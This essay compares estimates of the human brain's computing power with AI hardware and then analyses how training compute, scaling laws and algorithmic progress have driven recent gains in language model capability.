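The mechanistic method, to which Carlsmith gives the most weight, adds up the cost of simulating the brain's signals. A nerve cell, or neuron, sends brief electrical pulses called spikes along a fibre to thousands of other neurons. Each spike arrives at a junction called a synapse, where it makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect is the synapse's weight, the counterpart of a weight in an artificial network. The calculation is

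(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arriving spikes per second

(10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arriving spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP each) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

One FLOP per spike is enough if the program only has to add the synapse's weight to a running total. The allowance of 100 FLOP leaves room for complications. For example, the effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and one researcher allows 40 FLOP for this.

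Much of the difference from older estimates comes from the assumed firing rate. Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per second at every connection, but the brain does not have enough energy for neurons to fire nearly that often. Carlsmith cites a calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. At Carlsmith's firing rates, Kurzweil's 100 trillion connections would need between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s instead of 2 × 10¹⁶.

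The program must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, far fewer than it has synapses, but the program may need to update every neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second, even when no spike arrives. A very simple rule needs about 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. A popular model that reproduces many known firing patterns needs 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the flow of charged atoms through the cell's membrane, need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith thinks they are more detailed than necessary. In most of the models he considers, learning, which changes the weights, seems to multiply the computing needed by only a small factor, so he keeps the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

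The functional method estimates the computing needed to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain. It uses a part whose job a machine can already do. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion, as the retina does, takes 10⁹ calculations per second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses weight, neurons, synapses or energy, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and neural networks that predict its output more fully imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

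Carlsmith also tries the visual cortex, the region that interprets what the eyes send. An efficient image-recognition network needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to classify ten pictures a second. In his middle case, a network as good as a person would need 100 times as much, and the task occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain:

(10¹⁰ × 100) / (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

He calls the two assumptions "very made-up", so the agreement with the mechanistic range is only weak support for it.

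The limit method uses the brain's energy supply. According to Landauer's principle, a law of thermodynamics applied to information, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With the brain's 20 watts, a perfect computer could erase at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

That would allow 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each FLOP erased a single bit, and about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with the multiplier circuits of 2020, which erase many more bits per FLOP. These figures are not strict ceilings, because the brain does not have to work by erasing bits as a chip does. Several of Carlsmith's experts were still confident that the brain's real requirement is far lower.

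The communication method compares how fast signals travel inside brains and computers. AI Impacts took the ratio of arithmetic to communication in eight supercomputers, applied it to the brain and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The researcher Paul Christiano's comparison of the brain with a single V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith checked neither estimate.

In his shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith concludes that it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. These probabilities are his own subjective estimates, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

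### What the estimate may leave out

Carlsmith's greatest doubt about the firing calculation concerns dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives most of its signals. Simple models add up all the incoming signals at the cell body. But real dendrites can produce their own spikes, and signals that arrive close together on one branch can have a different effect from the same signals spread out.

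In 2020 the neuroscientist David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to reproduce a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex. They needed a network with seven layers, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to run. Simulating 100 billion neurons this way would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

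Carlsmith replies that this is a single result, that Beniaguev's team thought a smaller network might be enough, and that the brain may not depend on such exact timing. He also points out that predicting a system can take more computing than the system itself performs, as when forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane that couldn't do the supercomputer's work.

He has a more general argument from the shape of dendrites. Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs, and allow 1 FLOP for each addition and 10 for the rule that turns a sum into an output. Without dendrites, the cost is 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs arrive on ten branches, each of which applies its own rule, the cost is

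10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

The neuron can now do more interesting things with 11% more computing. A branching tree can't have more of these junctions than inputs, so the computing needed can rise at most about elevenfold.

This works only if the program processes every input at every moment. The mechanistic estimate is low because it counts only spikes, which arrive at each synapse perhaps once a second or less. If the program has to update a hundred or a thousand branches of every neuron each millisecond, the total could rise by a similar factor, as Carlsmith acknowledges. His argument makes the largest estimates less likely but doesn't rule them out.

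The brain also uses slower chemical signals. Neurons release molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the fluid between cells and act on whole groups of neurons. Glia, the brain's other cells, are about as numerous as neurons and can influence their activity. Carlsmith accepts that these signals matter to brain function but doubts that they add much to the computing needed. It may take several hundred spikes to release one packet of a neuropeptide, and one signal sent to thousands of cells carries less detail than thousands of separate signals. Neuroscientist Eve Marder cautioned him that slow and fast processes interact, so a model can't always treat them separately.

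The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows how the brain processes information. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording illustrated the problem in 2017 by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 1970s microprocessor. Although they could observe and alter every part of it, the methods did not reveal how its processing was organised. Neuroscientists have much poorer access to a living brain. Carlsmith replies that a high number remains possible, but that not knowing how the brain works is no reason to expect one. His reply is partly fair, but it also means that his estimate of 10¹⁵ depends heavily on which simple models he treats as the default.

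### Estimates since 2020

Later estimates have done little to settle the question, because several of them draw on Carlsmith or the same older literature. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and uses 10¹⁶, but warns that there is no standard answer. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from Carlsmith's figure and raises it to about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s (10²⁴ FLOP a year) for the tasks that are hardest to automate, to allow for the brain's efficiency. The model's range extends a hundredfold in either direction.

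*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives much higher estimates of 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by one method and 6.24 × 10¹⁸ by another. The first method multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike and 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, the fastest a neuron could fire if it never rested. With Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same formula gives roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from using the maximum firing rate instead of the average.

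### One brain beside one chip

Nvidia's B200, introduced in 2024, is rated at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the chip's rated speed is about twice the brain's. Programs usually reach only a third to a half of a chip's rated speed, which makes the two about equal. Even in 2020, an Nvidia V100 chip ran at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and the largest supercomputer at about 4 × 10¹⁷, so computers had already reached the speeds that Carlsmith found most plausible for the brain.

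The same figure allows a comparison of learning. A person of about 32 has lived for 10⁹ seconds, and the brain's total computing in that time is

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released in 2025. These are about 20 and 500 times the 32-year total. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. It also compares energy use, based on a power draw of 1,000 watts for the B200 and 20 watts for the brain.

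| If the brain does | 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 chips needed to match its speed | 1/225 of one | about half of one | 44 |
| Brain's total over 10⁹ seconds | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| GPT-4's training, relative to that total | 2,000 times | 20 times | one fifth |
| Grok 4's training, relative to that total | 50,000 times | 500 times | 5 times |
| Brain's FLOP per joule | 5 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
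| More efficient, at 2.25 × 10¹² FLOP per joule for the B200 | Chip, 4.5 times | Brain, 22 times | Brain, 2,200 times |

Even if the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, training Grok 4 took more computing than a brain does in 32 years, yet Grok 4 still could not do everything that a 32-year-old can. The brain's total would be larger only if it did several times more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, the highest figure that Carlsmith considers at all likely, it would do 10³⁰ FLOP in 32 years, or 2,000 times as much as Grok 4's training. On present evidence, a shortage of raw operations is probably not the main reason why people are still ahead of AI.

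### Why equal operations do not mean equal ability

A computer with enough FLOP/s still needs the right program. For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. At a million FLOP/s per neuron, the top of Carlsmith's range, simulating them would take about 3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, which any smartphone can manage. Yet in 2020 no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe models that now reproduce specific behaviours of the worm, but they also say that nobody knows which biological details a faithful copy of a brain would need.

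In machine learning, training produces the program and takes far more computation than running it does. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train. A chip that could run a brain-like program would therefore be of little use to someone who could not find or train that program.

The comparison with a human lifetime also leaves out evolution. A baby's brain starts with a structure and ways of learning that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas the weights of a new artificial network usually start as random numbers. People may also learn by a method that gets more from each operation and each example. Either would explain how a person learns more than Grok 4 did with a fraction of the computing. More hardware could partly make up for a less efficient method, but the FLOP count isn't enough to work out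 how much would be needed.

Equal ability doesn't require the same number of operations either. A language model with 100 billion weights uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At ten tokens a second, about three times as fast as people talk, it needs 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is less than Carlsmith's lowest mechanistic estimate for a brain. This is not a like-for-like comparison, because the brain is also seeing, balancing and controlling a body. But it fits Carlsmith's point that a different design may need fewer operations.

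### Energy and memory

The brain runs on about 20 watts, but whether that makes it more efficient than a chip depends on how much computing it does. In the table, the B200 is already more efficient if the brain does 10¹³ FLOP/s, while the brain is more than 2,000 times as efficient if it does 10¹⁷. Either way, the brain does everything a person can do on less power than a laptop uses. This difference in power use matters more for what AI costs to run, and how much of it there can be, than for what it can do.

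Memory favours the brain more clearly. Carlsmith cites an estimate that each synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. For 10¹⁴ synapses this gives

10¹⁴ × 4.7 / 8 ≈ 6 × 10¹³ bytes, or about 60 terabytes

and ten times as much for 10¹⁵ synapses. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 1,000 terabytes, although it gives the same source's figure as 4.7 distinguishable states instead of 4.7 bits, which would mean less than half the storage per synapse. A B200 has about 0.19 terabytes of fast memory. By this measure, it would take roughly 300 chips to hold the weights of one brain at the low estimate, and over 3,000 at the high one, even if a single chip could do all the arithmetic. Other work that Carlsmith cites puts a synapse's storage at one bit or less, which would reduce the number to 65 or fewer for 10¹⁴ synapses.

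A computer also has to move the weights from memory to its arithmetic units in time. If it fetches one byte for each arriving spike, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second require 10 to 1,000 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. A B200 has about 8 terabytes per second. Each synapse in the brain stores its weight where it is used, so the brain doesn't have to fetch it.

Zanichelli and colleagues say the main hardware obstacles to simulating whole mammal brains are now memory and the connections between processors, not raw speed. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of China's LineShine supercomputer. To save memory, their program recalculates the synapses' details when it needs them instead of storing them all. Because neurons fire rarely and send signals to scattered places, the average message was only 357 bytes,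 while the supercomputer's network works best with packets of several thousand bytes.

The simulation ran at 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of the 2.2 × 10¹⁸ that those nodes can reach in theory. The lower number depends partly on how detailed the model is and how fast simulated time passes, so it doesn't measure the brain's own speed. Matching the brain's size also isn't enough to make a network think. Feng and colleagues derived their network's broad structure from brain scans, which can't show the individual synapses where a person's skills and memories presumably lie.

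### How forecasts built on brain estimates have fared

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. In 1998 he expected that in the 2020s cheap computers would reach 10¹⁴ calculations per second, his estimate for the brain. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,599 graphics card for gamers released in 2022, comes close. Moravec also thought computing power determined how fast AI advanced. Conversational AI did arrive at about the same time as the card, but training it took thousands of more powerful chips, and it lacked the full range of human abilities.

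Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing by about 2023, assuming that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By his own later count, a dollar buys 500 billion calculations per second on a B200, so $1,000 buys 5 × 10¹⁴, a fortieth of what he assumed for the brain. At one doubling every sixteen months, closing that gap would take about seven years from the chip's introduction in 2024, which moves the date to around 2031. But Kurzweil has also published estimates of 10¹⁴ for the brain, and by that standard the forecast has already come true. Because the forecast can be right or eight years late depending on the estimate chosen, it is little help in predicting when AI will match people. Kurzweil's date for that, 2029, is still to come.

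Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to address the main weakness of these forecasts in her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" by also estimating how much computing it would take to train transformative AI. She defined this as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One anchor is the computing a brain does while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ FLOP before adjustments. Another is all the computing done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, which she put at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Between them are estimates for training a neural network that uses about as much computing as a brain. These vary with how long the network must work at a task before it learns whether it did well.

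Cotra then projected when someone could afford each amount of computing, given falling prices, better methods and growing budgets. Her median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036, partly because she had come to think that AI able to speed up AI research would be enough.

Developers have since passed the unadjusted lifetime anchor many times over without producing transformative AI. This counts against the simplest version of the idea, but it doesn't mean Cotra's forecast failed, because she gave this anchor little weight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that the whole approach is unsound because brains and computers use operations so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. The worm and the language model both give his objection some support, in opposite directions.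 The anchors span 17 powers of ten, so most of the forecast comes from how Cotra weighted them, not from biology.

### Whether the brain is itself a quantum computer

All these estimates assume that an ordinary computer can do the brain's work. The physicist Roger Penrose denied this in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argues that a mathematician can still see that such a statement is true, so mathematical understanding can't consist of following rules, and no computer can have it. Critics reply that the statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and that people can't be certain that their own reasoning is consistent.

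Penrose then looked for a physical process that no computer could imitate. He proposed that gravity ends a superposition after a time of roughly

t ≈ ħ / E

where ħ is a constant of quantum physics and E measures how much the masses in the superposed states differ in position. The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, and that each such event is a moment of consciousness.

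Even if Penrose is right, quantum computers would not give AI what it lacks. An ordinary computer can simulate any quantum computer, though often far too slowly to be useful, so quantum computers are also limited to what is computable. Penrose's theory requires new physics that the machines built by Google and its competitors don't use.

A more practical difficulty is that superpositions don't last in warm, wet surroundings. When a neuron fires, about a million charged atoms move across its membrane. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that collisions with nearby particles would destroy a superposition of firing and not firing after about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. He found that a superposition in microtubules would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neurons take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second to act, which is at least ten billion times longer than either.

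In 2002 Hameroff and two colleagues replied that Tegmark had modelled a different superposition from the one in their theory. They calculated that theirs would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still too short. They argued that ordered water and a gel around the microtubules might make it last long enough, but nobody has shown this in a living neuron.

Experiments since then have given no clear support. In 2021 physicists working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy looked for the faint radiation that the simplest model of gravity-driven collapse predicts, and did not find it. In 2024 researchers at Wellesley College in Massachusetts reported that rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. The result suggests that microtubules play a part in anaesthesia, but the drug could act by ordinary chemistry.

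Google's Hartmut Neven and colleagues proposed in the journal *Entropy* that a moment of consciousness arises when a superposition forms, rather than when it ends. The ultimate test would be to link quantum states in a person's brain to a quantum computer and see whether the person's experience expands. As a first step, the team suggested experiments with xenon, an anaesthetic gas, on fruit flies and on small clumps of lab-grown brain tissue. Xenon's isotopes are chemically almost identical but differ in mass and in nuclear spin, a quantum property. Spiropulu and Neven report that, in early, unpublished data, the isotopes differ in strength as anaesthetics.

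A study of mice in 2018 had already found that xenon isotopes with nuclear spin were weaker anaesthetics than those without it. If others confirm the effect, any explanation of how xenon works will have to include quantum physics. That would not show that the brain performs quantum computations, because spin can also change the rate of an ordinary chemical reaction. Spiropulu and Neven claim only that a confirmed effect would oblige scientists to consider quantum processes in theories of anaesthesia or consciousness.

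Consciousness is also separate from the capability gap. Carlsmith defines a task by its inputs and outputs, such as reading a problem and returning working code, and leaves open whether a machine that succeeds experiences anything. If consciousness depended on quantum effects, AI on ordinary chips might experience nothing and still outperform people at every task. Quantum hardware would matter to the gap only if the brain performed some useful task by a quantum calculation that ordinary chips can't do efficiently. None of these experiments tests for that, and nothing people can do suggests it. For example, people are very bad at factoring large numbers, a task at which quantum computers should excel.

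## What more computing has bought, and whether AI is at an early stage

A machine that already matches the brain's speed may still benefit from more computing power. For years, AI companies have multiplied the computing power used for their largest models, and AI has kept improving. But training methods and data improved over the same period, so researchers disagree about how much of the improvement came from hardware.

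### What a scaling law predicts

Engineers measure a language model's error by its loss. This is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or 13.5%. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and fitted a formula to their losses in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

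L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A/N^a is the extra error from too small a model, and B/D^b is the extra error from too little text. Together they make up the reducible error. E remains no matter how large the model and its data become, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Some of the original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph, and fitted the formula again:

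L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early. The resulting constants implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per weight, but the team trained its own model, Chinchilla, on about 20. The corrected formula also gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its advice on how to divide compute between weights and text.

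Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so ten times the compute allows roughly 3.2 times as many weights and 3.2 times as much text. The corrected formula then gives:

| Compute | Error from model size | Error from data | Reducible error | Total loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
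| Chinchilla | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.157 | 1.974 | 13.9% |
| 10 times | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.104 | 1.921 | 14.6% |
| 1,000 times | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.046 | 1.863 | 15.5% |

Ten times the compute removes 34% of the reducible error, and a thousand times removes 71%. Each halving of the reducible error takes about fifty times as much compute. xAI used roughly a thousand times Chinchilla's compute to train Grok 4, which at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is still the largest known training run, according to Epoch AI. Today's hardware can therefore supply the compute in the last row, but that row extends the formula well beyond the models that Hoffmann's team trained.

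### From lower error to skills

A rise from 13.9% to 15.5% could be the difference between a weak model and a strong one, because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them, such as the second half of a common phrase, need no reasoning. A model could get much better at the few that do, such as the last line of a calculation, with little effect on the average. Small gains also add up over long tasks. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes without a mistake 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 90% of the time.

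Test scores therefore tend to follow an S-shaped curve. They stay near zero while a test is too hard, rise quickly, and level off once it is too easy. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted such a curve to 809 models and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. For models from the same period and developer, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. What that is worth depends on where the model starts:

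| Starting score | With 10 times the compute | With 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 54% |
| 50% | 69% | 91% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

Researchers cannot predict from the loss or the curve which skills will improve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score on each of six tests that a model could achieve with a given amount of pre-training compute (the compute used in learning to predict text). On four of the tests, the estimate from older models also fitted newer ones to within 2%. In mathematics, newer models kept beating the estimate, so something other than pre-training compute was raising their scores.

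### How fast compute and capability have grown

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and the computing a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, so higher spending accounts for most of the growth and better chips for about a quarter of it.

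Some of the extra money went on longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that their length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. If longer runs and better chips account for factors of 1.4 and 1.49, the number of chips working at once must have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year to explain the rest of the growth in computing. Runs can't keep getting longer, because beyond about nine months it would be better to start later with newer chips and methods. Epoch expects developers to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, better chips and more of them would still increase computing by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

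To compare models that took different tests, Epoch and Google DeepMind researchers developed a common scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that each model m has a single capability C and each test b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

score(m, b) = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then finds the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same method to newer data and stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

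| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. With earlier, simpler models, the best score rose by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* instead dates the change to April 2024 and finds that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15.

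The index has no human score, so it can't show how far AI is from people or when it will catch up. It also combines different abilities into one number. Ho and colleagues mention an analysis of much the same data that found a second pattern, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which its author called "Claudiness". Most of the tests have answers that are easy to check, so work that calls for judgment has little influence on the score.

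The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024, while AI capability began to grow faster. The supply of chips can't by itself explain the faster growth in capability.

### How much better methods have contributed

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls. Ho and colleagues write a model's capability as

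C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is its training compute in FLOP, k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. They estimate k from families of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes, so that only compute varies. The average over three families of Meta's LLaMA models is 0.168. Among the best models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute for a given capability fell by a factor of

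e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 per year

At the same k, multiplying compute by five each year adds 0.168 × ln(5) ≈ 0.27 units a year. Adding the gain from better methods brings the total to 0.57, close to the 0.55 units a year that the best models actually gained. On these central figures, compute and better methods contributed about equally.

These estimates are very uncertain, though. One of the three families has a much lower k than the others, for reasons the researchers could not identify, and the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50. Better methods could then account for between a fifth and nine tenths of the gain.

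Other estimates vary just as widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 in which the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the factor at 16 to 60 a year for 2023 to 2025. It compares the most efficient models at each date, many of which match a level that larger models had already reached. Catching up is easier than reaching a level first, partly because developers can train a small model on a large one's answers.

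Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50, but warns that the evidence is poor. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and the usual estimates leave out most of the progress in reinforcement learning. A comparison of two OpenAI models needs few assumptions and implies a factor of 2 to 5 a year. The 2025 model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on a broad exam.

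Mertens and colleagues estimate that methods shared by all developers improved efficiency 7.5-fold over roughly 20 months. That is about 3.5-fold a year, in line with the other estimates. Their overall conclusion looks like the opposite because training compute grew much more, about 5,000-fold in their data, so they attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to it.

That number, which comes from comparing Meta's Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, looks too high. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so for the number to be right, GPT-4.5 would have needed 4 × 10²⁷, eight times as much as the largest training run known to Epoch. GPT-4 was also already available when Llama 2 came out, and was much better. Pre-training compute grew about tenfold over the two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Shared progress at 3.5-fold a year would have contributed slightly more than that, so an even split between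 compute and methods again seems about right.

### GPT-5 as a test case

OpenAI trained each GPT model before GPT-5 on more compute than its predecessor, usually about a hundred times more per generation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released five months earlier. GPT-5 still scores 12 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a gain that would have taken two years at the rate of progress before reasoning models.

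Epoch's explanation is post-training, the stage that follows pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers had typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to use reinforcement learning so effectively that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. A model could then reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. According to Epoch, OpenAI applied the new methods to a smaller model because using them on one as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, data and time than OpenAI had.

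Larger training runs still improved models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used Meta's eight Llama 3 models, which came out within eight months and range from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, to predict the benefit of ten times as much compute. GPT-4.5 improved at least as much as predicted, but spending the same money on post-training produced a larger improvement.

Developers could scale up post-training with little extra compute only while it was a small part of the total. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for post-training. Increasing post-training tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110, and increasing it a hundredfold raises the total to 200. Another tenfold increase raises it to 1,100. Epoch expected developers to reach this limit within about a year and then return to larger training runs, and predicted that GPT-6 would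 probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 also shows how little of a company's computing goes into the training run that produces a model. Based on press reports, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research computing at about $5 billion in 2024 and its projection for 2025 at about $9 billion. GPT-4.5 probably cost a little less to train than Grok 4, which cost $500 million. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went into experiments, rather than final training runs or answering users. GPT-5 may have had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5 but used more computing in its development overall.

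### Why compute and methods are hard to separate

Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which require chips. A company limited to the chips it had in 2026 would lose some of its future algorithmic progress as well as its larger training runs. An estimate that attributes half of past gains to methods therefore understates hardware's contribution.

Some methods also work better with more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from 2025, compares the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM design. According to Epoch AI, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend continues to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage would exceed 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from two changes, the switch to the Transformer and the better balance between weights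 and text that Hoffmann's team found.

The many smaller improvements since 2017 made little difference at any size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also found that combining them produced a smaller gain than their separate gains multiplied together. Much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions may be the growing benefit of a few old ones as chips multiplied. The evidence is weak at large scale, however, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the result for 10²³ is an extrapolation.

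Better data also makes efficiency gains harder to measure. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Many developers now train models on text written by larger models, and the smaller model's total rarely includes the compute used to produce that text.

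### Ord's case for a slowdown

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, thinks the recent gains will be hard to repeat. In essays summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he argues that reinforcement learning improves language models much less for each increase in compute than pre-training or longer reasoning does.

Ord's reason is that a model learns little from each attempt in reinforcement learning. In pre-training, it gets a correction for every token of text. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that this is between a thousand and a million times less efficient. He also thinks the skills learned this way carry over less well to other tasks.

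According to Ord, reinforcement learning helped mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. But a company has to pay for that reasoning every time someone uses the model. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers needs fifty times the inference compute of one that writes 200. Ord suspects that the cost of having AI agents do longer tasks is rising faster than the length of the tasks. Since post-training was no longer cheap and pre-training had stalled, he expected some slowing in 2026 and more from 2027.

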